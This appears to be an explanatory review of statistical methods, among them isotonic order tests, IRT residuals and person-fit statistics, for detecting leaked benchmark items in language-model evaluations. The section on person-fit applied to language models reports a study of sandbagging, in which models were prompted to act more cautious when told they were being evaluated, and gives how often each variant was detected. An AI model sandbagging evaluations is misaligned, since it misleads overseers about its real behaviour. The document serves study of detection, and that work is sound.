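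Item success rates are fairly repeatable. Hu and colleagues compared separate batches of answers from Qwen3-8B and found that the items' success rates in the two batches had a rank correlation of at least 0.84 on all six benchmarks. The test treats the answers to an item as independent draws with a fixed chance of success, which is reasonable if the evaluator samples each answer separately.

The next step is isotonic regression, which finds the sequence of rates that never falls along the model order and has the smallest squared distance from the observed rates. The pool adjacent violators algorithm computes this sequence. It starts with each model as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher rate than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their average rate. It stops when no drop remains.

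For the leaked item that only model 3 recalls, models 1 to 6 are expected to get 1, 2, 17, 7, 11 and 15 answers right out of 20 each, rounded to whole numbers. The first drop is from model 3 to model 4, so the algorithm pools their answers into a block with a rate of 24/40, or 0.60. That is still above model 5's rate of 0.55, so model 5 joins the block and the rate becomes 35/60, or 0.583. Model 6's rate of 0.75 is higher than that, so the pooling stops.

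| Model | Right answers out of 20 | Observed rate | Fitted rate | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.583 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.583 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.583 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last column shows how badly the fitted rates explain each model's answers. Its total is the likelihood-ratio statistic D. If fᵢ is the fitted rate of model i,

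D = 2 Σ [kᵢ ln(rᵢ/fᵢ) + (T − kᵢ) ln((1 − rᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ))]

where Σ means the sum over all models, ln is the natural logarithm, and any term with a count of zero is zero. When every model gives the same number of answers, the isotonic fit is also the non-decreasing sequence under which the observed counts are most probable. D therefore compares the best explanation that obeys monotonicity with the best explanation of any kind. If the observed rates never fall, D is 0.

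In the example, D is 11.17, so the observed counts are e^(D/2) ≈ 267 times as probable under the observed rates as under the fitted ones. That ratio exaggerates the evidence, because the observed rates always fit at least as well as any others. To judge whether 11.17 is unusual, we need to know how large D tends to be on items that obey monotonicity.

### Calibrating D

The size of D on an orderly item depends on the unknown true success rates. Random variation rarely puts a weaker model ahead when the rates rise steeply, but often does when they are all equal. Hu and colleagues therefore use the worst case. In principle, an item's score is the highest probability, under any non-decreasing set of true rates, of a D at least as large as the one observed.

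They approximate that maximum by simulation. For six models and 20 answers each, they chose 217 non-decreasing sets of rates, some flat, some rising steadily and some rising in steps. They simulated 200,000 sets of counts from each, repeated the isotonic fit for each set of counts, and recorded how often D reached a given value. An item's score is the largest of the 217 resulting proportions, with a small correction to keep it above zero. BSDProbe flags the item for human review if the score is 0.05 or less.

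For a flat item, a formula approximates the answer without simulation. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2017) gives this formula in a study of ranking institutions such as hospitals. If six equally good models are tested, pooling can leave one to six blocks, and the weights below are the probabilities of each number. With l blocks left, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 6 − l degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of that many squared standard normal variables.

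| Blocks left after pooling | Weight | Degrees of freedom | Chance of exceeding 11.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120/720 | 5 | 0.0481 |
| 2 | 274/720 | 4 | 0.0247 |
| 3 | 225/720 | 3 | 0.0108 |
| 4 | 85/720 | 2 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 15/720 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 1/720 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 0.021, so a flat item would have a D of 11.17 or more about once in 47 times. This probability puts the leaked item below the review threshold of 0.05.

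Al Mohamad and colleagues assume normally distributed measurements, but the data here are counts of right answers. *Wald type and Phi-divergence based test-statistics for isotonic binomial proportions* (2014) also gives a mixture of chi-squared distributions for ordered proportions, but only in the limit of large samples. Twenty answers is a small sample when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, so the simulated score could differ somewhat from 0.021.

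### What the test can miss

The leaked item is borderline even though model 3 recalls its answer 80% of the time. By the large-sample formula, D must reach about 9.1 to meet the threshold. If model 3 had answered correctly 16 times instead of 17, which could happen by chance, D would be 8.67 and the probability 0.059, so the item would count as orderly.

Weaker recall would probably go undetected. If model 3 recalls the answer with probability 0.3, its expected count is about 9, compared with 7 for model 4. The true rates are still reversed (0.44 for model 3 and 0.35 for model 4), but D is only 0.42.

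Some of this insensitivity comes from calibrating the test to the worst case, a flat item. *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* warns that likelihood-ratio tests of the same kind, applied to groups of people, can have too little power to detect violations when they assume a flat item. A flat item is also implausible, because test designers choose items on which ability should matter. In the worked example, models 1 and 2 have very low success rates and model 6 has a high one. If we knew that their true rates were well separated from those of the other three, only models 3, 4 and 5 could produce drops. The formula for three models would then give a probability of about 0.002 instead of 0.021.

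Passing the test therefore does not show that an item is orderly. The same paper on Bayes factors proposes a measure that can give evidence for monotonicity as well as against it. Before seeing any answers, the analyst treats every order of the success rates as equally likely, so for six models the expected order has a probability of 1/720. The analyst then calculates the probability of that order given the answers. If it is above 1/720, the data favour the expected order over no restriction, and the new probability divided by 1/720 measures how strongly.

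Bayes factors can also test a looser order, in which a model may do worse than the one just below it but not worse than any model further down. This order suits families in which the ranking of adjacent models is doubtful. The observed counts for the leaked item break even the looser order, because model 5 has fewer right answers (11) than model 3 (17).

### How many answers each model needs

Hu and colleagues tested how much the test's decisions depend on T. They took the 20 stored answers from each Qwen3 model, drew random subsets of 5, 10 and 15, and recalibrated the test for each subset size. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same decision, flagged or not flagged, as with all 20 answers, averaged over 100 repetitions.

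| Benchmark | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 64.8 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| MMLU | 82.2 | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| TriviaQA | 87.7 | 94.2 | 97.4 |
| PopQA | 91.0 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| MATH | 93.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 96.7 | 98.3 |

On GPQA, the test's decision with five answers per model differs from its decision with 20 on more than a third of the items, and even with 15 answers about one decision in ten changes. Agreement is high on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, largely because the test flags few of its items. With 20 answers it flags only about 9%, so a rule that never flagged anything would agree on 91%, barely less than the 94% the actual test reaches at T = 5.

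These percentages probably overstate how well the decisions would hold up in a new experiment. The subsets come from the same 20 answers as the reference decision, and at T = 15 each subset contains three quarters of them. The reference decision is also uncertain, as the difference between 16 and 17 right answers in the worked example shows.

More answers would help with items near the threshold. If each of the six models gave 40 answers instead of 20 and the success rates stayed the same, D would double to 22.3 and the large-sample probability would fall to about 0.0002. The cost would also double. Even 20 answers per model means 120 per item, or nearly 1.7 million for the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. An auditor could save money by screening all the items with a few answers each and then sampling the suspicious ones again. The second test should use only the new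 answers, because the auditor chose those items for their unusual results in the first round.

As T grows, D also becomes sensitive to drops too small to matter. With thousands of answers, a fall from 0.60 to 0.58 would flag an item. A low D means that a drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the drop is large, so the success rates should be reported alongside it. In the worked example, the fall from 0.85 to 0.35 is more informative about possible recall than the value of D.

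### Limits of the order test

The threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee that BSDProbe wrongly flags at most 5% of orderly items. That guarantee would require the maximum over all non-decreasing sets of rates, and some set outside the 217 might produce large values of D more often. Hu and colleagues checked the rate of false flags with separate simulations, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it stays at or below 5% for every possible set.

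The calibration also treats the model order as known, although it is estimated from the same items, and more answers per model cannot correct a wrong order. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both scored 95.98%, so only their place in the original list decided which counted as stronger. Swapping models 3 and 4 in the worked example would change the counts to 1, 2, 7, 17, 11 and 15, lower D from 11.17 to 4.44, and raise the large-sample probability from 0.02 to 0.30.

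The threshold applies to each item separately and does not control the number of false flags across a whole benchmark. If 1,000 flat items each had a 5% chance of a false flag, the test would flag about 50 of them. Flagged items are therefore candidates, and their number alone does not show how many real reversals a benchmark contains.

BSDProbe is meant to help people find items that need review, and Hu and colleagues did not test it on items known to have leaked. The six flagged items they describe in detail all had problems with their content or scoring. A low score means the answers fit poorly with the assumed order, whatever the reason.

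Isotonic regression can also screen items without ranking the models. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) fit the results on one item as a non-decreasing function of the results on another, and measure how much of the variation the fit explains. They repeat this for many pairs and average the values for each item. An item with a low average has little in common with the rest of the benchmark, so it is reviewed first. The method ranked known bad items ahead of good ones well on three AI benchmarks, but the known faults were wrong keys, faulty grading, ambiguity and questions that tested the wrong skill, not memorization.

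This approach needs no model order, so it avoids ties and uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models. However, if the same models had memorized many leaked items, results on those items would tend to agree, and the items' averages could look normal. Hardy and colleagues also do not investigate why an item fits badly, so their score, like D, cannot separate memorization from other causes.

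## Measuring unexpected successes by individual models

The order test gives one result per item and does not identify which model caused it. In the worked example, models 3 and 4 both contribute heavily to D, although only model 3 recalled the answer. To find a model that succeeded where it was expected to fail, an auditor needs a prediction for every cell of the response matrix. A fitted IRT model provides these predictions, and the residual measures how far each observed answer is from its prediction.

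### The standardized residual

Let p be the predicted probability that a given model answers a given item correctly, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standardized residual is

r = (y − p)/√(p(1 − p))

The denominator is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. If p = 0.02, the denominator is 0.14, so a wrong answer gives r = −0.14 and a right answer gives r = 0.98/0.14 = 7. For a right answer, r simplifies to √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0.2 and 3 at p = 0.1.

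Here the model succeeds 2% of the time, and each success gives r = 7. A matrix with 1,000 such cells would contain about 20 residuals of 7 without any memorization. Residuals this large would almost never occur if they were normally distributed, but a single answer does not follow a normal distribution.

The residual is more informative when a model answers the same item several times. If the model is right k times out of T, then r = (k − Tp)/√(Tp(1 − p)). In the earlier example, model 3 had a 0.20 chance of working out the leaked item. One right answer out of one gives r = 2, while 17 out of 20 gives r = 7.3. The residual also picks up the weaker recall that the order test missed. With a recall probability of 0.3, model 3 gets about 9 of 20 answers right, and r is 2.8. Without recall, its chance of getting 9 or more right would be about 1%. The residual is more sensitive than the order test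 here because it compares model 3's results with its own expected performance, not with model 4's results.

This calculation treats p = 0.20 as known, but in practice p is an estimate. More answers reduce the effect of luck but do not correct a wrong estimate of p.

### Person-fit and leaked exam questions

Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to a test-taker's whole set of answers. They flag people whose answers are improbable for their ability, such as a candidate who passes hard items and fails easy ones. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes person-fit as one of five recognized statistical approaches to detecting test fraud. One of the most popular of these statistics is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985:

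l_z = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)/√(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The sums are over items. The weight w is positive for items the candidate is expected to pass, negative for items the candidate is expected to fail, and zero at p = 0.5. Unexpected successes and unexpected failures therefore both lower l_z, and a strongly negative value means the set of answers is improbable.

An invented test has five easy items, each of which a candidate has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and five hard items, each with a 10% chance. The table shows l_z for three sets of answers, calculated first using the candidate's true ability and then using the ability that best fits the answers.

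| Answers | Easy items right | Hard items right | l_z, true ability | l_z, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 5 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Knew two hard items | 5 | 2 | −1.05 | 0.30 |
| Knew two hard items, missed two easy ones | 3 | 2 | −3.16 | −3.16 |

Prior knowledge of two hard items lowers l_z if we know the candidate's true ability. But if we estimate ability from the same answers, the two extra successes raise the candidate's score from 5 to 7. This raises the ability estimate, and the predicted chance of passing a hard item rises from 0.10 to 0.42, so the two successes look ordinary. The statistic detects prior knowledge only when failures on easier items keep the ability estimate low, so a candidate who knew all five hard items would just appear to have very high ability.

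Estimating ability also makes the values of l_z vary less than a standard normal distribution, even when nobody cheats, so the usual cutoffs flag too few people. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derives a simpler form of it. In simulated 12-item tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, a common version of the corrected statistic flagged 1.7% of honest candidates and Sinharay's flagged 1.2%. He warns that these statistics test for any departure from the model, so a test aimed at a specific kind of cheating may be more powerful. He also advises investigators to combine the statistics with other evidence, such as seating charts, video or interviews.

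Some exam researchers do model leaks specifically. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) assumes that candidates who know a leaked item always answer it correctly, and that knowing it does not depend on ability. This is the two-route model with a recall probability of 1 for some people and 0 for everyone else. Both assumptions fit language models poorly, because their recall is often partial and usually rises with size. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) uses response times as well as answers to estimate the probability that each item is compromised. An exam board must then weigh the cost of replacing an item against the harm of keeping it.

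Measuring ability on items that nobody has seen avoids the inflated ability estimate. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) did something similar with a published set of four reasoning questions. It compared 396 people who had seen at least one of them with 75 who had seen none, and used a separate set of questions to put both groups on one ability scale. Two of the four questions were easier for the exposed group, with difficulty falling from −0.51 to −1.63 and from −1.07 to −3.18. The unexposed group was small and assignment was not random, but the result suggests that exposure to a test can help more on some items than on others.

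### Person-fit applied to language models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calculated l_z for language models, counting safe responses as correct answers. They were looking for sandbagging, or behaving differently in an evaluation to distort its result. A system prompt told each test model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the prompt applied to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or to items containing a trigger phrase.

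They set the cutoff from data instead of assuming a normal distribution. On 196 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, they used the value below which 10% of 171 ordinary models fell. At that cutoff, l_z flagged 90% of runs in which the caution applied to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout.

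The difference has the same cause as in the invented exam. When a model is more cautious on every item, its ability estimate shifts, and its answers then look normal for a safer model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these cases by comparing each model's estimated ability with its earlier estimate. If memorization behaves similarly, l_z would be better at finding a model that memorized a few hard items than one that memorized most of a benchmark. The experiment did not include contaminated models, so its detection rates do not carry over to leaked questions. A 10% false-alarm rate would also be high for accusing a model of contamination, since about 17 of the 171 ordinary models would be flagged.

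### Residuals for 18 frontier models

A residual identifies both the model and the item involved in an unexpected result, while a person-fit statistic identifies only the model. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used residuals to look for contamination in results from 18 models by eight developers. It fitted one ability per model in each subject area, and a difficulty and a slope for every item. The data combined right and wrong answers on benchmarks with scores for open-ended responses from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Every slope was forced to be positive, so the predicted score on an item could not fall as ability rose.

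To test the residuals, Li and colleagues changed wrong answers by weak models on hard items to right answers. They then ranked all cells by residual and measured how well the ranking separated altered cells from the rest. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen altered cell has a larger residual than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

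The area was above 0.995 in coding, mathematics and general knowledge when the predictions came from a model fitted to the original data. Refitting the model to the altered data gave weaker results, though still better than chance, because the refitted model partly adjusts to the altered answers, which makes the added successes look less unexpected. Suppose that none of the 18 models solved an item and someone changes the weakest model's answer to right. With abilities held fixed and no other constraint on the parameters, the best-fitting curve that doesn't fall with ability is now flat. It gives every model a 1/18 chance of success, so the weakest model's residual is √17, about 4.1. In a family of six models, it would be only √5, about 2.2.

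#### An easy test

The 0.995 result is weak evidence about real contamination, because the experiment put the false successes where residuals are bound to be largest. For a right answer, r depends only on p and grows as p shrinks. Li and colleagues chose the failed cells with the lowest product of the model's average accuracy and the item's average accuracy, which are roughly the cells with the lowest p. The remaining wrong answers all rank below the altered cells because their residuals are negative. Only natural successes can rank above the altered cells, and most of those occur where p is high and residuals are small.

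Leaks also affect easy items and strong models. A model that recalls the answer to an item it had a 60% chance of solving gets a standardized residual of only 0.8. If it would have solved the item anyway, recall does not change the matrix of right and wrong answers.

The reference fit also had the advantage of using the same models' original answers to the same items, including the wrong answers that the experiment later changed. An auditor who receives a new model has no uncontaminated answers from it and must estimate its ability from results that may already include recall. Li and colleagues consider the clean reference realistic where a benchmark has a trusted earlier calibration. It is reasonable to take the item parameters from that calibration, but it does not provide the new model's ability.

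Even an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 can leave many false alarms when few cells are contaminated. The general-knowledge set has 300 benchmark items, which give 5,400 cells. If 0.5% of these were false successes, there would be 27 of them, and each would rank, on average, below about 27 uncontaminated cells. The area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for this imbalance, ranged from 0.80 to 0.99.

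#### Natural anomalies

Li and colleagues also listed three real answers with residuals above 3.5. The largest residual, 5.36, came from Llama-4 Maverick, the lowest-ranked of the 18 models, on a multiple-choice question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The question asks which genetic disorder linked to chromosome 2 raises patients' basal metabolic rate most. The model's predicted chance of success was 0.03. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have recalled the answer from medical question-and-answer text.

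They call this a candidate, not a confirmed case, and list guessing, grading errors and narrow but real knowledge as other possible explanations. The obvious follow-up is to reword the question without changing its meaning, which they left to future work. They had only one response from each model to each question, so they can't tell whether Llama-4 Maverick would answer correctly again.

Guessing alone could explain much of the anomaly, because the fitted curve can predict a chance of success lower than that of a random guess. The effect is easiest to calculate for another of the three cases, in which GPT-4.1 chose the next number in a sequence from four options. Its predicted chance of success was 0.04 and its residual was 4.81. Adding a floor of 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly, would raise the prediction to 0.28 and lower the residual to 1.6.

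### Guessing rates as a sign of contamination

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, looked for contamination in the item parameters instead of in individual answers. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate four properties of each item. The curve is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the guessing floor, which they call the guessing rate, and d is the highest chance of a correct answer that even a very strong model can reach. They fitted this curve to answers from 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Many items had unusually high guessing rates, which they interpret as a sign that the content or answers may have been in the models' training data. They call this contamination a risk in their discussion, but write in their summary of findings that benchmarks "exhibit data contamination in numerous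 items".

The stronger statement does not follow, because a high c means that weak models do well on an item, and they may do so because the item is easy, its wording gives away the answer or they guessed. Zhou and colleagues suggest the multiple-choice format as a possible reason for high rates on ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU. They cite no comparison with items known to have leaked when they discuss the finding.

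There are also too few answers per item to estimate c well. Each item has four parameters and at most 12 answers, and only four of the 12 models were deliberately chosen as weak. If those four guessed independently among four options, at least three would be right on about 5% of items. On MMLU, luck alone would then produce about 700 items on which the weak models do surprisingly well.

Zhou and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by refitting the method to random subsets of the data. The guessing rates from these subsets had correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 with those from the full data. The subsets contained different items but the same models, so the check does not show whether c would stay the same with 12 other models. Flagging items by a high c could also miss many leaks. If only one weak model memorized an item, it adds one right answer among the four. If recall rises with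 ability, the leak can appear as a steeper slope or lower difficulty instead of a higher c.

### What small model pools do to the estimates

Unlike human exams, which have many test-takers and relatively few questions, AI benchmarks usually have few models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions, using item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks. Because they generated the answers, they could compare the estimates with the true values. They tested four estimation methods, including a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, the type of network that PSN-IRT uses. The classical methods could become too computationally demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there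 were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Both conditions could apply to a family with a few small models and several large ones of similar ability.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reports from the same work that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. His own simulations were more encouraging about difficulty. With 27 or 54 simulated coding agents and the same slope for every item, estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Difficulty is probably the easiest item property to estimate, particularly when the slope is fixed. Slopes are harder, and residuals are very sensitive to them. Under the basic IRT curve, the residual of a right answer is

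r = e^(a(b − θ)/2)

so it grows exponentially with the slope a.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable slopes can be even with many more models. They split up to 192 models into two halves, found the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and fitted the same items in the other. Without statistical priors to limit extreme values, the slopes in the second half were on average only 28% as large as in the first on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, they were 68% and 76% as large. If a model's ability is 2 units below an item's difficulty, a correct answer has a residual of 7.4 when the slope is 2, but only 1.8 when the slope shrinks to 28% of that value.

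The problem is worst when every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, because a steeper curve then always fits better and only a prior or penalty stops the slope from growing. Li and colleagues report a slope of 72.7 for a programming problem that five of their 18 models solved. A model with ability 0.1 units below the problem's difficulty would have a predicted chance of less than one in a thousand of solving it, and a success would give a residual of about 38. The ability estimates in that subject had a typical standard error of 0.04, so a small error in a model's estimated ability could change the residual greatly.

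An auditor with a family of six models could take the item parameters from a larger pool of models and estimate only the six abilities. This works better statistically, but any contamination in the pool affects the predictions. If most models in the pool memorized an item, the item looks easy, and a small model's success on it looks normal.

Damaged records can also distort the fit. In one run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Bulut found that the summary reported a 69.6% success rate but the task file marked every task as failed. Another run had a similar mismatch. He advises checking the answers against reported scores before fitting anything.

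Bulut also follows the advice of Jiang and colleagues to simulate answers from the fitted model and check how well a new fit recovers its parameters. An auditor can use the same simulations to calibrate residuals. The simulated models answer by ability alone, so the largest residuals after refitting show how extreme an unexpected success can look without memorization.

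## Reversals caused by chance and uncertain model order

Models that answer by ability alone can still produce reversals. A model may answer the same question differently between attempts. Retraining the same design with different random settings produces a model that gets different questions right. The assumed order of the models may also be wrong, or two models may be too close to rank. Asking each model the same question many times removes only the variation between attempts.

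### Variation between attempts

Small models are especially inconsistent. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models of 2 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question ten times. Even at low temperature, the models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Models of 50 to 80 billion parameters seemed much more consistent. In a matrix with one answer per cell, the small models' rows are therefore the noisiest, and those are the rows where an auditor looks for surprising successes.

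*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how misleading single answers can be by comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, both at 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. When each model answered once, 329 items changed between right and wrong from one model to the other, but 83 of these showed no reliable change when each model answered ten times. Single answers also missed 179 of the 425 items that did change reliably.

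Repetition fixes these errors, but it doesn't explain why a model's success rate on an item is high or low.

### Models that guess the same way every time

A model that does not know the answer to a question may still give the same answer on every attempt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if the model's most likely response and 15 random samples all have the same meaning. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found several GPQA questions on which all samples gave the same wrong option, even when different people ran the test under different conditions. Part of this agreement came from the position of the options. One model chose option D too rarely regardless of its content, and the model's accuracy fell when the options were shuffled.

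If such a habit happens to lead to the keyed option, the model gets the item right every time without knowing anything about it. Suppose that six models each settle at random on one of four options and never change their choice. Each has a 0.25 chance of settling on the right one. The results are orderly only if all the models that succeed are stronger than all those that fail. For k successes, just one arrangement meets this condition, and its probability is 0.25^k × 0.75^(6−k). Adding the cases from k = 0 to k = 6 gives

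0.1780 + 0.0593 + 0.0198 + 0.0066 + 0.0022 + 0.0007 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.267

The other 73% of items show a reversal, although no model has memorized anything.

The order test would flag all of these items. With 20 answers per model, even the mildest case, a model with 20 right answers ranked directly below one with none, gives a D of about 55, and a D of about 9 is enough for a flag. The flag is correct, because the weaker model is more likely to succeed on that item. If the same six models made a fresh guess on each attempt, their true success rates would all be 0.25 and the test would flag only about 5% of items.

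Usually some of the larger models can answer without guessing, so fewer models guess. The table shows how often a reversal occurs in a family of six models when only the weakest ones guess and all the stronger ones answer correctly.

| Models that guess | Reversals with four options | Reversals with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 33.6% |
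| 6 | 73.3% | 40.2% |

These figures assume that the models guess independently. Models from one family share much of their training and may tend to pick the same options, and if they all pick the same one there is no reversal. Shuffling the options between attempts would also help, because a preference for a position would then appear as ordinary variation between attempts. It would not help if a model always picks the same wrong answer, wherever it appears.

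### Differences between training runs

Training begins from random parameter values and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a different model. Developers rarely train a large model twice, so the evidence on how much the seed affects answers to individual questions comes mostly from small models.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT in five sizes, from the four-layer Mini to the 24-layer Large. They pretrained each size ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times per task, which gave 50 models per size on each task. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2).

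In a simple comparison on MNLI, Large appeared to do worse than Base, the next size down, on 4.5% of items. But two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8% of items, while their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. A different pretraining seed changed about 2% more of the answers.

To separate this noise from real decline, Zhong and colleagues averaged each item's results over all the runs of each size and compared the sizes. They then compared two mixed groups, one with five of the small pretrained models and five of the large ones, and the other with the rest, so any difference between the groups was due to chance rather than size. On an item where the large model is truly at least as good, a big drop is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the real sizes. Any excess of big drops between the real sizes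 is therefore a lower bound on the share of items where the larger model is truly worse.

On MNLI, the success rate fell by at least 40 percentage points from Mini to Large on 4.22% of items. The mixed groups produced a drop that large on only 0.35%. Large was therefore worse than Mini on at least 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy was about ten points higher. Across the three tasks, Zhong and colleagues estimated this share to be at least 1% to 4%.

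The researchers also checked whether wrong labels explained the decline. The first author examined a mix of ordinary items and items that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong, without knowing which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the declining items had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of the ordinary ones. Faulty labels therefore explain only some of the decline, and the researchers saw no pattern in the correctly labelled items. Unequal exposure to the test is an unlikely cause, because all sizes learned from the same pretraining text and none was fine-tuned on the test items. An auditor who treated every confirmed reversal as memorization would probably have been wrong about these items.

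With only two pretrained models per size, the method showed that Large was worse than Mini on at least 1.9% of MNLI items. This is an estimate of how many items decline, and two runs per size are too few to identify which ones. An auditor of a released model family usually has only one run per size. For example, 20 answers from Qwen3-4B all come from a single training run, so they can't show whether another Qwen3-4B, trained with a different seed, would also get the item right.

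Later work found similar results in models that generate text. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 on two science tests. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If both models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were also outliers in accuracy, so a model family released with one of those runs would have had an unusual largest model.

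The random seed probably matters less for larger models, at least in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Zhong and colleagues found less variation between pretraining runs for Large than for Base, but more variation from fine-tuning as models grew. If the fine-tuning result holds for current models, their final tuning could be an important source of arbitrary differences.

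On some tasks, the random seed can determine whether a model has an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes, some models did well and the rest did badly. A small model that did well would beat a larger one that did badly on a whole class of items, which could look as if that part of the benchmark had leaked into the small model's training data.

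Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to see how much its answers vary by chance, but versions saved during training may give a rough estimate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores vary over the last few saved versions, because retraining large models with new seeds takes too much compute. If the developer has released those versions, an auditor could check whether the answer to a single item changes between them. An item that the small model gets right in one saved version and wrong in the next gives little reason to suspect memorization.

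#### A recent counterpart

Cacioli's study is the closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment, but it compares successive versions of a model instead of sizes. Besides the Llama pair, he tested Qwen2.5-7B against Qwen3-8B, again with ten answers per item. Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, yet accuracy fell reliably on 12.7% of the items. Among the items that changed reliably in either direction, the median change was nine answers out of ten.

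Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many declines would appear if the versions were interchangeable. Qwen's 254 declines were below 299, the cutoff for the top 5% of shuffles. Two equally good models could therefore produce that many declines, although the two Qwen models do truly differ on these items. For Llama, he reports 270 declines, which is above the cutoff of 229. But he also reports that 10.3% of the 2,000 items declined, which is only 206 items and below the cutoff, so the Llama result is uncertain.

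### How many items the order test flags

The order test flags far too many items for each flag to suggest a leak. Hu and colleagues applied the test to six benchmarks with three sets of six models: the Qwen3 family, the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mixed set of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The table shows the percentage of items flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
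| GPQA | 56.25 | 48.21 | 57.59 |
| MMLU | 31.80 | 26.78 | 31.04 |
| TriviaQA | 25.28 | 25.82 | 36.96 |
| PopQA | 20.04 | 20.34 | 27.48 |
| GSM8K | 8.87 | 3.79 | 28.13 |
| MATH | 8.18 | 4.25 | 7.27 |

The rates for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and MATH are below the 5% false-flag rate that the threshold allows, so they provide no evidence of real reversals. The rates are highest on GPQA, where more than half of the 448 questions are flagged in two of the three sets.

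Guessing probably contributes a lot to GPQA's high rate, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29.02% and 29.69%, and the three smallest Qwen2.5 models all scored below 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) also reports accuracy close to the guessing level on GPQA for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

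A rough calculation shows that stable guesses could produce a rate this high. Suppose that a model can answer some questions correctly without guessing and has a 0.25 chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Qwen3-0.6B's score then implies that it can answer about 5% of GPQA without guessing, and Qwen3-32B's score of 57.81% implies about 44%. Suppose also that each model's share includes every question in the weaker models' shares, and that all guesses are stable and independent. Together, these shares and the reversal rates for four options predict reversals on 57% of the questions, close to the 56.25% that the test flagged.

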